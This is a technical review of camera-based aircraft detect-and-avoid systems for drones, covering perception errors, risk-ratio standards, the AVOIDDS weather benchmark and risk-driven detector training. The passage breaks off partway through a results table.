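# Robustness of camera-based aircraft detect-and-avoid systems to changing conditions and adversarial attack

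## How a camera-based detect-and-avoid system works and how its input can mislead it

A detect-and-avoid (DAA) system finds nearby aircraft and steers its own aircraft clear of them. On a crewed aircraft, the pilot does this by looking out of the window. US flight rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft and to stay "well clear" of those with the right of way. A drone has no pilot on board, so it needs an electronic substitute before it can fly where its operator cannot watch the surrounding sky. A camera-based system photographs the sky and passes the images to a neural network, a program trained on labelled images to recognize aircraft. Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the aircraft it must avoid the intruder.

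Airliners have carried the automatic Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) for decades. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates their range from the reply times. Many aircraft also broadcast their satellite-derived position through ADS-B. Both methods depend on equipment on the other aircraft. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that gliders and ultralights may have no transponder at all. Only a sensor such as a radar or a camera can detect these non-cooperative intruders.

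Radar measures distance far better than a camera does, but it is heavier, uses more power and costs more. Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) say in *Demonstrating ViSafe* that these constraints make radars and transponders unsuitable for small drones, so they built a camera system instead. Their conclusion is probably too strong for the larger drones. Transport Canada chose to test three airborne systems that it expected drone operators to propose for flights beyond their sight, and two of the three were radars.

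### From image to manoeuvre

One example is ViSafe, which the Kapoor team developed at Carnegie Mellon University. When a light aeroplane approaches from ahead, two cameras on the ownship film it, and an onboard computer processes the video eight times a second.

The software begins with two successive greyscale frames of 1,224 by 1,024 pixels. It estimates how far the ownship's motion shifted the picture and cancels that shift, so that anything still moving against the background stands out. An intruder on a collision course produces little such movement. If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, the intruder stays at the same bearing and only grows larger in the image.

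The detection network then takes the aligned frames and produces a map of scores that peaks where an aircraft's centre should be. For each peak, it estimates the size of a box around the aircraft, the aircraft's distance, and how far the aircraft has shifted since the previous frame. The software repeats detection on small crops around the strongest peaks. A separate classifier then sorts the crops into aircraft and everything else, which removes many false alarms.

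The tracker then assigns each detection to a track, which is a running estimate of one intruder's position and motion. It uses the estimated shift to calculate where the aircraft was in the previous frame. If an existing track ended close to that spot, the tracker adds the detection to it; otherwise it starts a new track.

A spot in an image gives an aircraft's direction but not its distance. An aircraft of width $W$ at range $r$ covers $w = fW/r$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length of the camera in pixels. Rearranging gives $r = fW/w$, so software that assumes a width of 11 m for an aircraft 9 m wide will place it 22% too far away. ViSafe's network learns to estimate distance from examples instead of applying this formula, but its input contains no more direct evidence of distance. Kapoor and colleagues found that their range estimates were noisier than their angle estimates, so they used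 a separate Kalman filter for each. A Kalman filter blends a prediction with each new measurement according to how uncertain each one is. Both filters assume that the intruder flies at constant velocity.

The avoidance logic receives the resulting range, bearing, speed and heading. In ViSafe, it enforces only that the horizontal distance between the aircraft never falls below a set threshold. The controller changes the ownship's speed and turn rate only when the planned flight path would violate that condition. TCAS uses rules of thumb. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, and if the aircraft would pass too close too soon, it chooses either a standard climb or a standard descent, whichever leaves more vertical separation. It then picks the mildest instruction in that direction that achieves the required gap. TCAS's successor, ACAS X, weighs many possible positions of the intruder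 instead of one best estimate.

Some tests of camera-based avoidance cover only part of the chain. In the simulator from *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023), the network only has to detect the intruder. Once it does, the simulator gets the intruder's position by interrogating it, as a transponder query would, and passes it to the avoidance logic. This kind of test can show how missed aircraft affect safety, but it leaves out the harm caused by wrong distance estimates.

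### What each perception error does to the manoeuvre

The National Research Council of Canada measured most of the relevant errors in a single set of flights. Ellis and Jennings (2024), in *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023*, describe how the council mounted Iris Automation's Casia X camera system and two radars on a Bell 205 helicopter that stood in for a drone. A Harvard training aeroplane and a smaller Bell 206 helicopter flew at it on planned near-collision courses. Inertial navigation units on both aircraft recorded the intruder's actual position.

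When the network misses an intruder, the avoidance logic does not react to it and the ownship takes no evasive action. In the trial, the camera missed 2 of the 59 intruders that flew above the horizon and all 18 of those below it, where the ground formed the background. (The trial's summary table gives 22 misses in total, not the 20 that these counts add up to.) Iris Automation replied that the trial used its May 2022 software and that later versions do much better against cluttered backgrounds, but these flights could not test that claim.

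Late detection leaves the logic with a real threat and too little time. The geometry works against any optical sensor here. A model of human pilots from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, updated and released, gives the rate at which a searching pilot spots an aircraft as

$$\lambda = \beta \, \frac{A}{r^2} \, e^{-2.996\,r/R}$$

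where $A$ is the visible area of the aircraft, $r$ its range, $R$ the atmospheric visibility and $\beta$ a measure of how effectively the pilot searches. Doubling the range cuts the rate to a quarter even in perfectly clear air. Haze takes a further toll: at the limit of visibility, where $r = R$, the exponential term leaves 5% of the clear-air rate. The model's constants come from human eyes, but a camera faces the same shrinking target and the same loss of contrast.

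In the Canadian flights, the camera first detected intruders at an average distance of 1,103 m (standard deviation 456 m). This gave an average warning of 22 seconds before the predicted collision (standard deviation 14 seconds). Ellis and Jennings calculate that in one fast case, with the aircraft closing at 85 m/s, detection at 1,100 m leaves 13 seconds. They conclude that a remote pilot would not have time to receive the data and decide, and that even an automatic manoeuvre might not always finish in time. For comparison, Underhill and colleagues allow ten seconds between a pilot first seeing an intruder and starting the manoeuvre.

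A false alarm makes the ownship manoeuvre to avoid an aircraft that isn't there. In a crewed cockpit, nuisance alerts distract pilots and reduce their trust in the system. On a drone that reacts automatically, the unneeded turn or descent may carry it towards traffic that it would otherwise have passed safely. Designers can suppress false alarms by requiring more confidence before the system reports an aircraft, but the system then misses more aircraft. The Canadian camera produced no false alarms, and Ellis and Jennings think this tuning probably weakened its detection below the horizon. By contrast, one of the radars, the EchoFlight, reported 2,812 false tracks, many from ground reflections, which the analysts had to filter out afterwards using the intruder's true position. It also missed 10 of 49 intruders.

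Range errors change when the logic acts. An overestimate makes the manoeuvre start late or come out too weak, while an underestimate makes the ownship turn early or unnecessarily. On average, the camera placed the helicopter 180 m too far away and the aeroplane only 35 m too far. Ellis and Jennings suspect that the software sometimes mistook the helicopter for an aeroplane and therefore used the wrong size, though they did not confirm this. At a closing speed of 85 m/s, 180 m is about two seconds of flight. Noise in the range also affects closing speed, which the system derives from changes in range. At eight frames a second, a jump of 10 m between two frames looks like a speed of 80 m/s. Filtering smooths out such jumps, but heavy filtering also makes the estimate slow to respond when the intruder turns.

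A lost track can interrupt a manoeuvre that has already begun. ViSafe's safety controller is active only while data on the intruder is available. If detections stop and later resume too far from the old track, the tracker starts a new one and has to estimate the velocity again. TCAS withholds its instruction when the intruder's position is highly uncertain. This avoids a manoeuvre in the wrong direction, but it also means TCAS may give no instruction when the encounter is real.

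### Scores for the detector and scores for the flight

Researchers usually test a detection network on a test set, labelled images that they kept out of its training. Precision is the share of its detections that are right, and recall is the share of the aircraft that it finds. If 100 images contain one aircraft each, and the network draws 90 boxes of which 81 enclose an aircraft, precision is 81/90 = 0.90 and recall is 81/100 = 0.81. Each box also has a confidence value, and lowering the threshold for keeping a box generally raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number by averaging precision over all levels of recall. Mean average precision (mAP) averages that number over the object classes and, in many benchmarks, also over several standards of how closely a box must fit.

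None of these scores measures collision risk. If misses were independent, even a network with a recall of 0.5 per image, processing eight images a second, would miss an intruder for a full second only once in 256 times. But real misses are seldom independent. A hillside that makes an aircraft hard to detect in one frame is still behind it in the next, so a network with much higher recall can miss the same intruder for the entire approach.

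Aviation engineers therefore count outcomes for the aircraft, such as near mid-air collisions (NMACs). An NMAC occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same time. Underhill and colleagues use estimates that 2.5% of NMACs become collisions when both aircraft are crewed, and between 0.06% and 0.1% when one is a small drone.

"Well clear" is a wider margin, and the US rule that requires it doesn't specify a distance. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) explains that, for drones, standards bodies have replaced the pilot's judgement with a cylinder of airspace that other aircraft must stay out of. ASSURE is a research alliance funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the study was still awaiting FAA review when last updated in October 2025.

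The risk ratio measures how much good a system does:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without it})}$$

Both probabilities refer to the same encounter set, a collection of simulated or flown meetings between two aircraft. In an invented set of 1,000 equally likely encounters, 100 end in an NMAC if nobody manoeuvres. With the system running, 22 of those 100 still do, and the manoeuvres cause 8 more NMACs in encounters that would otherwise have been safe. The risk ratio is (22 + 8)/100 = 0.30. Underhill and colleagues report the two parts separately, as an unresolved ratio (here 0.22) and an induced ratio (0.08), because many induced NMACs point to a hazard in the avoidance logic itself. Engineers calculate the same kind of ratio for losses of well clear.

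Missed aircraft set a minimum risk ratio, since the system cannot manoeuvre to avoid an aircraft it does not detect. In the Canadian trial, the camera missed 3.4% of aircraft above the horizon and 100% below it. Let $b$ be the share of would-be NMACs in which the intruder stays below the horizon. Even with flawless manoeuvres against every detected aircraft, these miss rates give a risk ratio of at least $0.034(1-b) + b$, which exceeds the 0.30 limit once $b$ is above about 0.28. Failing to detect aircraft below the horizon can therefore be enough to exceed the limit, although this calculation is based on a small trial of 2022 software and is not a measured risk ratio.

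The standards body ASTM International set the 0.30 limit in its specification F3442. According to Underhill and colleagues, the 2020 edition requires an NMAC risk ratio of 0.30 against crewed aircraft without ADS-B. ASSURE, citing the 2023 edition, gives the same value for non-cooperative intruders and adds a ratio of 0.5 for loss of well clear. Both figures apply to the intruders for which a drone most needs a camera. They do not apply to cooperative aircraft, whose broadcast positions the drone can use.

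The current edition is ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025). It covers drones up to 25 ft across that fly below 100 knots in low- and medium-risk airspace and meet both cooperative and non-cooperative traffic. ASTM's free summary gives the scope but not the numerical limits, so it is safest to read 0.30 and 0.5 as values from earlier editions. The limits may also change, because in July 2025 ASTM opened a *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) to refine the risk ratios. The evidence for review includes the studies by ASSURE and by Underhill and colleagues.

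Underhill and colleagues simulated pairs of crewed aircraft whose pilots both look out and manoeuvre, and obtained risk ratios between 0.004 and 0.24 in three-mile visibility. A drone at the 0.30 limit does worse than that. The researchers still judge the limit safe, because an NMAC with a small drone rarely becomes a collision, and because their simulation overstates how well pilots do by giving them exact knowledge of the other aircraft's position and speed. The first reason depends on the drone being small, so it does not justify the same limit for larger aircraft.

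### Inputs that differ and inputs that someone alters

A network can achieve high precision and recall in testing and still fail in flight, because these scores average its performance over images much like those it trained on. Changing conditions and adversarial attacks can both expose it to images unlike these.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it receives in use. It can happen without an attacker, as when the sun sets, snow covers the ground, or an aircraft type appears that was not in the training images. Smyers and colleagues cite earlier findings that accuracy often drops under such changes, especially when a network has relied on a coincidence in its training data. For example, if nearly all the training images showed intruders against open sky, a network could score well by finding dark specks on a smooth background. A test set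 from the same source would contain the same coincidence, so this shortcut would work there too.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that someone chooses to make the network err. It may alter pixel values directly or be a printed pattern that the camera films. Even small changes can be enough. Suppose a detector adds up all $n$ pixels of an image, each with a positive or negative weight of size $a$, and reports an aircraft when the sum is high. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$ mostly cancels out and typically shifts the sum by about $\varepsilon a \sqrt{n}$. An attacker who knows the weights can move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction and shift the sum by $\varepsilon a n$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times as much. For one ViSafe frame, with about 1.25 million pixels, that factor is roughly 1,100. Real networks are not simple sums,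 though many behave approximately like one for very small changes, and an attacker who can only paint an aircraft controls far fewer pixels. Even so, testing a network on random noise reveals little about how it will handle adversarial perturbations, because random noise almost never shifts all the pixels in the harmful direction.

The difference between natural conditions and attacks also matters for the risk ratio. An engineer can estimate how often haze or low sun occurs, weight those encounters accordingly in the encounter set, and recalculate the ratio. Weather records can't be used to estimate how often an attack will occur. An attacker can also choose the conditions in which the detector is weakest, and a pattern fixed to an aircraft stays in view across frames, so the misses it causes may not average out over the approach.

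## The AVOIDDS simulator: what weather, place and aircraft type do to detection and to collisions

Researchers need images and encounters from each kind of weather to measure how weather affects collision risk. Staging near-collisions is expensive and dangerous, so Smyers and colleagues at Stanford University generated the images and encounters in X-Plane 11, a commercial flight simulator with photorealistic graphics. In 2023 they released the images, two trained detectors and the encounter simulator as the AVOIDDS benchmark.

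### A detector trained on everything and one trained in fair weather

The dataset has 72,000 images, each showing one intruder as the ownship's camera would see it. The researchers divided them equally among six cloud types, four regions and three aircraft: the four-seat Cessna Skyhawk, the twin-propeller King Air C90 and the Boeing 737-800 airliner. The simulated date is always 1 January, and the time is between 08:00 and 17:00. Most intruders are close, at an average range of about 400 m for the two smaller aircraft and 600 m for the Boeing. Based on the distributions the researchers sampled from, only about 7% of intruders are beyond 1 km. In the Canadian flight trial, by comparison, the camera first detected intruders at 1.1 km on average.

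Smyers and colleagues trained two copies of YOLOv8s, a network with 11.2 million parameters that draws boxes around objects in a single pass over the image. They trained the full detector on all 64,800 training images and the fair-weather detector on 6,944 images taken around Palo Alto before 15:00 under clear sky, high cirrus or scattered cloud. They scored both on 7,200 images not used in training, then tested both in 8,640 simulated encounters, 30 for each combination of cloud type, region, time of day and aircraft. The NMAC frequency below is the share of encounters that ended in an NMAC.

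| Condition | mAP, full detector | mAP, fair-weather detector | NMAC frequency, full detector | NMAC frequency, fair-weather detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.143 | 0.165 |
| Clear | 0.856 | 0.687 | 0.158 | 0.188 |
| High cirrus | 0.900 | 0.827 | 0.134 | 0.153 |
| Scattered | 0.887 | 0.841 | 0.142 | 0.157 |
| Broken | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.146 | 0.156 |
| Overcast | 0.882 | 0.747 | 0.138 | 0.163 |
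| Stratus | 0.783 | 0.684 | 0.142 | 0.174 |
| Palo Alto | 0.900 | 0.865 | 0.144 | 0.160 |
| Boston | 0.885 | 0.722 | 0.147 | 0.163 |
| Oshkosh | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.140 | 0.157 |
| Reno | 0.865 | 0.719 | 0.141 | 0.180 |
| Cessna Skyhawk | 0.750 | 0.643 | 0.157 | 0.179 |
| King Air C90 | 0.852 | 0.761 | 0.132 | 0.164 |
| Boeing 737-800 | 0.983 | 0.891 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Morning | 0.872 | 0.785 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
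| Midday | 0.866 | 0.799 | 0.140 | 0.148 |
| Afternoon | 0.878 | 0.831 | 0.144 | 0.153 |
| Late afternoon | 0.846 | 0.657 | 0.149 | 0.181 |

The fair-weather detector has a lower mAP in every row, mainly because it drew more wrong boxes. It found slightly more aircraft than the full detector (recall 0.928 against 0.907), but its precision was 0.884 against 0.997. On 7,200 images with one aircraft each, that works out to about 880 wrong boxes for the fair-weather detector and about 20 for the full one. Some of these boxes may lie on the aircraft but fit it too loosely to count as correct.

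The fair-weather detector did worse in unfamiliar places and light, largely as expected from distribution shift. Its mAP was 0.035 lower than the full detector's around Palo Alto, where it had trained, but 0.163 lower around Boston and 0.146 lower around Reno. The gap was 0.189 in the late afternoon, when some images show dusk. But it was only 0.041 around Oshkosh, which was also new to the detector. Among cloud types, the gap was unexpectedly largest in clear sky, which the detector had trained on, rather than in overcast or stratus, which were new to it. The clear-sky test images come from all four regions and all hours, so the gap there may come from unfamiliar ground and light.

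Smyers and colleagues plausibly conclude that detectors need training data from a full range of conditions. However, their comparison can't separate the effect of narrow conditions from that of scarce data, because the fair-weather detector had only about a ninth as many training images. A third detector, trained on 6,944 images from across all conditions, would have shown how much each contributed. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) ran a control of this kind with simulated drone images, replacing part of a large training set with the same number of bad-weather images and testing on real footage. Detection improved on their own fixed-camera recordings but not consistently on the larger public datasets. They advise adding weather images to a general training set instead of substituting them.

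### Why clear sky scored badly

Both detectors had a lower mAP in clear sky than under most kinds of cloud, which Smyers and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that an intruder blends into the terrain when the air is clear, or that it stands out against the paler background of clouds.

The results offer some evidence that terrain is not the whole cause. Cirrus is thin cloud far above the aircraft and leaves the ground about as visible as a clear sky does, but the full detector scored 0.900 under cirrus, its best result, and 0.856 in clear sky. The paler background explains this difference better, though only for intruders seen against the sky. The full detector also scored 0.847 on intruders lower than the ownship, which usually have ground behind them, and 0.884 on those higher up. For the fair-weather detector, height made almost no difference (0.764 and 0.763).

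Neither idea accounts well for the fair-weather detector. Its recall in clear sky was 0.918, close to its average, but its precision was 0.818. An aircraft that blends into its background should cause missed detections rather than false ones. Perhaps sharply visible ground in unfamiliar regions contains more shapes that the network mistakes for aircraft. Researchers could check this by scoring each cloud type separately for intruders above and below the ownship, since the dataset records both for every image.

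### Better image scores did not reliably mean fewer collisions

In each encounter, both aircraft fly straight at 60 to 70 m/s and approach each other roughly head-on. If the ownship doesn't manoeuvre, they are closest after 40 seconds, at most 100 m apart horizontally and 30 m vertically, which counts as an NMAC. When the network detects the intruder, an open-source avoidance program, VerticalCAS, uses a precomputed table to choose whether to climb, descend or carry on. VerticalCAS is loosely based on the vertical logic of ACAS X.

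With the full detector, 14.3% of encounters still ended in an NMAC, compared with 16.5% with the fair-weather detector, a difference of about 190 encounters. That difference is roughly four times its standard error, so it is very probably not due to chance. Of these two detectors, the one with the higher mAP also had fewer NMACs.

Within a single detector, mAP was a much poorer guide to NMAC frequency. The full detector had its lowest cloud-type mAP in stratus, at 0.783, but its NMAC frequency there was an ordinary 0.142. Clear sky had a better mAP of 0.856 and the highest NMAC frequency, 0.158. With 1,440 encounters per cloud type, the difference of 0.016 in NMAC frequency is only about 1.2 standard errors, so the encounters don't show that clear sky is more dangerous. However, the large loss of image accuracy in stratus caused no measurable rise in NMACs, so they don't support using mAP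 to ban flights in stratus while allowing them in clear sky.

The fair-weather detector shows a mismatch between mAP and NMAC frequency that has stronger statistical support. Its mAP was nearly the same in the morning (0.785) and at midday (0.799), but its NMAC frequency fell from 0.178 to 0.148, a gap of 2.7 standard errors. With so many rows to compare, one gap of this size could still be due to chance.

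The full detector found the Boeing far more easily than the King Air, and the avoidance logic issued instructions for 28% of each encounter with a Boeing and 16% with a King Air, or 14 and 8 seconds of a 50-second encounter. The extra alerting brought no visible gain in safety, as the NMAC frequencies were 0.141 for the Boeing and 0.132 for the King Air, a difference well within chance. The simulated Boeing flies at the same 60 to 70 m/s as the other aircraft. A real one usually flies that slowly only near take-off and landing, so early detection would give less time to avoid it in other phases of flight.

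Smyers and colleagues report a negative correlation between mAP and NMAC frequency. Across the six cloud types, the correlation works out at −0.90 for the fair-weather detector but only −0.23 for the full one. Six points are too few to make much of either value, but the strong relationship may not carry over to a better-trained network.

Part of the mismatch comes from the ranges at which mAP rewards detection. The full detector's recall was 0.983 within 150 m, 0.960 from 150 to 500 m, and 0.818 beyond that. About 62% of the test images show an intruder within 500 m. At a closing speed of 130 m/s, 500 m leaves about four seconds before the aircraft meet, and the time for a useful manoeuvre is shorter still. If both aircraft are at the same height and heading straight for each other, the ownship must gain 30.5 m (100 ft) of vertical separation before the horizontal gap shrinks to 152 m (500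 ft). From range $r$ in metres, this requires an average climb or descent rate of

$$v = \frac{30.5 \times 130}{r - 152}\ \text{m/s}$$

At 500 m, the required climb rate is 11.4 m/s, or about 2,200 ft per minute, with no allowance for the time an aircraft takes to start climbing. At 1 km, it is 4.7 m/s. Good recall at close range therefore raises mAP but does little to prevent an NMAC. The first detection beyond 1 km matters far more, yet it barely affects mAP. In earlier work that the benchmark extends, Stanford researchers therefore trained a detector to avoid the errors that add most to collision risk.

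Intruders also appear in different places in the test images and the encounters. They can be anywhere in the camera's view in the test images, but the two aircraft in an encounter are at nearly the same height, so an intruder 1 km away is within 2° of the horizon. A cloud type that hides aircraft high or low in the frame would therefore reduce mAP but have little effect on the encounters.

Some of the NMACs may be unrelated to the network's accuracy. Smyers and colleagues say the intruder is typically within the camera's view, which implies that sometimes it isn't. At the widest crossing angle in the set, an intruder flying at the same speed as the ownship stays 40° to one side of the ownship's nose. The avoidance logic may also fail against an intruder that the network has detected. A run with perfect detection would have measured these failures, but Smyers and colleagues don't report one.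 If these failures make up a large share of the 14.3%, they would hide much of the effect of weather.

### What the simulated encounters leave out

Every encounter in the set would end in an NMAC without avoidance, so the NMAC frequency of 0.143 is also the risk ratio for this set. That is well below the 0.30 limit that ASTM set in earlier editions of its standard. But the set contains no safe encounters that a bad manoeuvre could turn into an NMAC, so the induced part of the ratio is zero by construction, and false alarms add almost nothing to the ratio.

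Wrong boxes may even help, because any detection prompts the simulator to supply the intruder's true position and motion. Smyers and colleagues describe no check that the network's box lies on the intruder. Without one, a box around a hilltop would give the avoidance logic the real aircraft's position and could prevent an NMAC. This would favour the fair-weather detector, which drew far more wrong boxes, so the true gap between the detectors could be wider than the reported difference between 0.143 and 0.165.

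Using true positions probably makes the results too good. The effect of the missing tracker is harder to judge. AVOIDDS treats each image separately, so one missed detection leaves the logic without information that a tracker would have carried forward. But a real tracker needs several detections to estimate speed, while the simulator supplies the exact speed after one.

The range of weather is also narrow. The six conditions differ in cloud, and none includes snow or fog. Lenhard and colleagues tested snow and fog by re-rendering simulated scenes of drones over city streets, with the camera and drone in the same positions. Averaged over several YOLO networks, snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while false alarms barely changed. In AVOIDDS, the full detector's recall varied by at most 8.4 points between cloud types. The drone scenes use surveillance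 viewpoints and a different simulator, so their figures can't be applied to air-to-air encounters, but they suggest that AVOIDDS leaves out some of the worst weather.

Smyers and colleagues drew new random encounters for each combination of conditions, so differences in flight path add noise to the comparison between clear sky and stratus. Repeating the same encounters in each condition, following the method of Lenhard and colleagues, would show more clearly which NMACs the weather caused. The simulator already supports this.

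### Synthetic aircraft and real ones

AVOIDDS's result for intruders seen against the ground looks too good compared with real flights. In simulation, a ground background reduced the full detector's mAP only from 0.884 to 0.847. In the Canadian trial, the camera missed all 18 intruders below the horizon. The comparison is loose because the simulated aircraft were much closer and the software was different, but X-Plane's terrain may be an easier background than real fields and woods. Smyers and colleagues themselves call for more work on the gap between simulated and real images.

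The gap between simulated and real images can be very large. *LAA3D* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) contains 15,000 real images of small drones, air taxis and helicopters and 600,000 simulated ones. Its detector estimates each aircraft's position in three dimensions, and a detection counts only if that position is within a few metres of the true one (up to 24 m for helicopters). When tested on real images, a detector trained only on simulated images scored an mAP of 4.83 out of 100, while the same design trained on real images scored 43.77. For helicopters, the simulation-trained version scored 0.06. The real images had more sensor noise and sharper detail, and the researchers think such differences reduce accuracy most for distant objects.

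This test is harsher than drawing a box because it requires an accurate position. The result suggests that the distance estimates AVOIDDS bypasses may become much less accurate in the move from simulation to reality. Most of the aircraft in Wu and colleagues' data are within 100 m of the camera, and the simulated views imitate surveillance from buildings and moving platforms. Their result is therefore a reason for concern about detect and avoid, but it does not measure how well those systems perform.

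Detectors trained on synthetic images sometimes work on real ones. *Drone Detection using Deep Neural Networks Trained on Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that a drone detector trained entirely on synthetic images performed well on MAV-Vid, a collection of real drone footage. That may be an easy test, since a network trained on MAV-Vid itself scored 97.8%. According to *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025), the usual remedies for a large gap are to mix real images into the training data or to fine-tune on them afterwards. Fine-tuning raised the score of Wu and colleagues' simulation-trained detector from 4.83 to 53.88, ten points above the version trained only on real images. Training in simulation can therefore be valuable even when the network performs very badly before fine-tuning.

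Testing on synthetic images raises a different problem, because a detector's overall score can fall even when it finds more of the aircraft. *Bootstrapping Corner Cases* (Lyhs, Hinneburg and colleagues, 2025) used a generative network to insert aircraft into photographs of empty sky and landscape. A detector trained only on real images scored an mAP of 0.701 on real images and 0.329 on the generated ones. Its precision fell from 0.866 to 0.542, which the researchers think happened because it found the aircraft but often assigned them to the wrong one of eight classes. Its recall rose from 0.654 to 0.713. Avoidance depends more on finding an aircraft than on identifying its type, and the higher recall suggests that the generated aircraft were, if anything, easier to find than real ones. The inserted aircraft all appear in the upper half of the image, so the result doesn't cover intruders seen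 against the ground.

Synthetic images might still show which network is best, even if the absolute scores they give are wrong. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on drone images of the ground. For debris on roads, four systems ranked in the same order on real and synthetic images. For people and vehicles, the synthetic images put a different detector first and reversed three of the six pairwise rankings, although the researchers did not calculate the uncertainty of those reversals.

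This matters because researchers still rank new networks on AVOIDDS images. In 2026, Raza, Stansbury and Gharami, in *Aircraft Detection*, reported an mAP of 94.2% for DETR, a transformer-based network, against 89.1% for YOLOv9 and 88.5% for YOLOv11. They calculated DETR's mAP by a less strict method than the other two, so precision and recall are safer to compare. DETR's recall was 96.3% and YOLOv9's was 84.7%, but YOLOv9 was about 2.5 times faster. Raza and colleagues report no tests on real images or in simulated encounters, whereas Kapoor and colleagues tested ViSafe in real flights. It is therefore unknown whether DETR's higher recall would hold on real images, and whether its slower processing would use up the warning time it gains.

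## Training a detector to avoid the errors that cause collisions

Ordinary training does not weight misses by the danger they create. Missing an intruder that is too close to avoid counts as much as missing one the ownship still has time to avoid. This is partly why mAP was a poor guide to NMACs in AVOIDDS. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculated how much each error adds to the risk of collision and used the result to train a detector. In simulation, this detector had up to 37% fewer NMACs than a conventionally trained one, with almost the same precision and recall.

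Corso and colleagues first worked out the method on a simpler problem, using a motor to balance a pendulum upright while a network estimates its angle from camera images. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to the right. If the network estimates 0.4, the motor still pushes in the correct direction. If the network estimates 0, the motor does nothing and the pendulum starts to fall. Both estimates are wrong by 0.2, so the usual squared-error penalty is the same for both.

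### From perception errors to collision risk

Risk is hard to calculate directly from images because the same two aircraft positions can produce many different pictures. Corso and colleagues therefore replaced the camera and network with an error model, written $\pi_e(\epsilon \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each error $\epsilon$ when the true situation is $s$. For aircraft, $\epsilon = 0$ if the network detects the intruder and $\epsilon = 1$ if it misses it. To estimate these probabilities, they ran a conventionally trained detector on 10,000 simulated images. They then fitted a small network that predicts the chance of detection from the height difference between the aircraft and the time left before they lose horizontal separation.

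The next step was to treat the errors as actions in a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a situation that unfolds in steps. Each action has a penalty, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The action is usually the controller's choice, but here the controller is fixed and the perception error is the action. After a detection, the controller may order a climb or descent at 8 m/s, but after a miss it does nothing.

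The cost at the end of the encounter is 150 minus the vertical gap in metres, so a smaller gap means a higher cost. The calculation works backwards from the end. At one second before the end, it finds the possible final gaps after a detection and after a miss. At two seconds, it combines those results, weighted by the probability of a detection or a miss in the following second, and it repeats this step back to 41 seconds. This gives a full distribution of future costs, $Z(s,\epsilon)$, for each error in each state. The calculation took less than ten seconds on one desktop processor.

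### Conditional value at risk

A distribution of costs must be reduced to a single number to guide training. The simplest choice is the average, but two errors can have the same average cost even if only one is dangerous. Suppose one error always leaves a vertical gap of 75 m, and another leaves any gap from 0 to 150 m with equal probability. The average cost is 75 in both cases. Corso and colleagues count a vertical gap below 50 m as an NMAC if the aircraft are also within 100 m horizontally. Within that horizontal distance, the second error would cause an NMAC a third of the time, and the first never would.

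Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over only the worst outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \ge \text{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right]$$

$\text{VaR}_\alpha(X)$, the value at risk, is the smallest cost that $X$ stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, CVaR averages the worst 20% of outcomes. In the example, the first error still has a value of 75. For the second, the worst 20% of costs lie between 120 and 150, so the CVaR is 135. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the ordinary average, while moving it towards 1 leaves only the worst possible outcome. (Corso and colleagues sometimes describe CVaR in words as the average of the worst $\alpha$ share, but their formula averages the worst $1-\alpha$.)

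The risk function is then $\rho_\alpha(s,\epsilon) = \text{CVaR}_\alpha[Z(s,\epsilon)]$, the CVaR of future cost if the network makes error $\epsilon$ now and its later errors follow the error model. Corso and colleagues introduced $\alpha$ because the error model comes from an existing detector and won't exactly match the errors of the detector they are about to train. A higher $\alpha$ makes the estimate more pessimistic to allow for this mismatch.

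### Two ways to use the risk function

One use is to add a risk term to the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\rho_\alpha(s,\epsilon)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the normal loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. Detection poses a technical problem, because the network reports an aircraft only when its confidence $\hat{p}$ passes a threshold. A small change in confidence usually leaves that decision the same, so training would get no signal about which way to adjust. Corso and colleagues solved this by blending the two risks according to confidence:

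$$\rho_\alpha(s,\hat{p}) = \hat{p}\,\rho_\alpha(s,0) + (1-\hat{p})\,\rho_\alpha(s,1)$$

For example, suppose the risk is 60 after a detection and 100 after a miss. Raising the confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the blended risk from 80 to 64, so training pushes the confidence up. If the aircraft will collide regardless of the network's output, the two risks are equal and the added term has no effect.

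The risk function can also determine which training images to generate. Each state receives the weight

$$w_\alpha(s) = \max_\epsilon \rho_\alpha(s,\epsilon) - \rho_\alpha(s,0)$$

which is the extra risk from the worst error compared with no error. The program proposes random states and keeps each with a probability proportional to its weight. It then places the aircraft accordingly in the flight simulator and records an image. States with a collision seconds away get low weights because detection comes too late to help. The highest weights go to states with just enough time to escape. At 8 m/s, the ownship needs a little over six seconds to gain 50 m of height, during which two aircraft approaching head-on at 50 m/s each close by about 625 m. Detections therefore matter most beyond that distance.

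Corso and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ on the pendulum and measured how many time steps it stayed upright, up to a maximum of 500. The table gives the mean and standard error over five training runs.

| Training | With added risk term | With risk-weighted images |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 234 ± 62 | 152 ± 89 |
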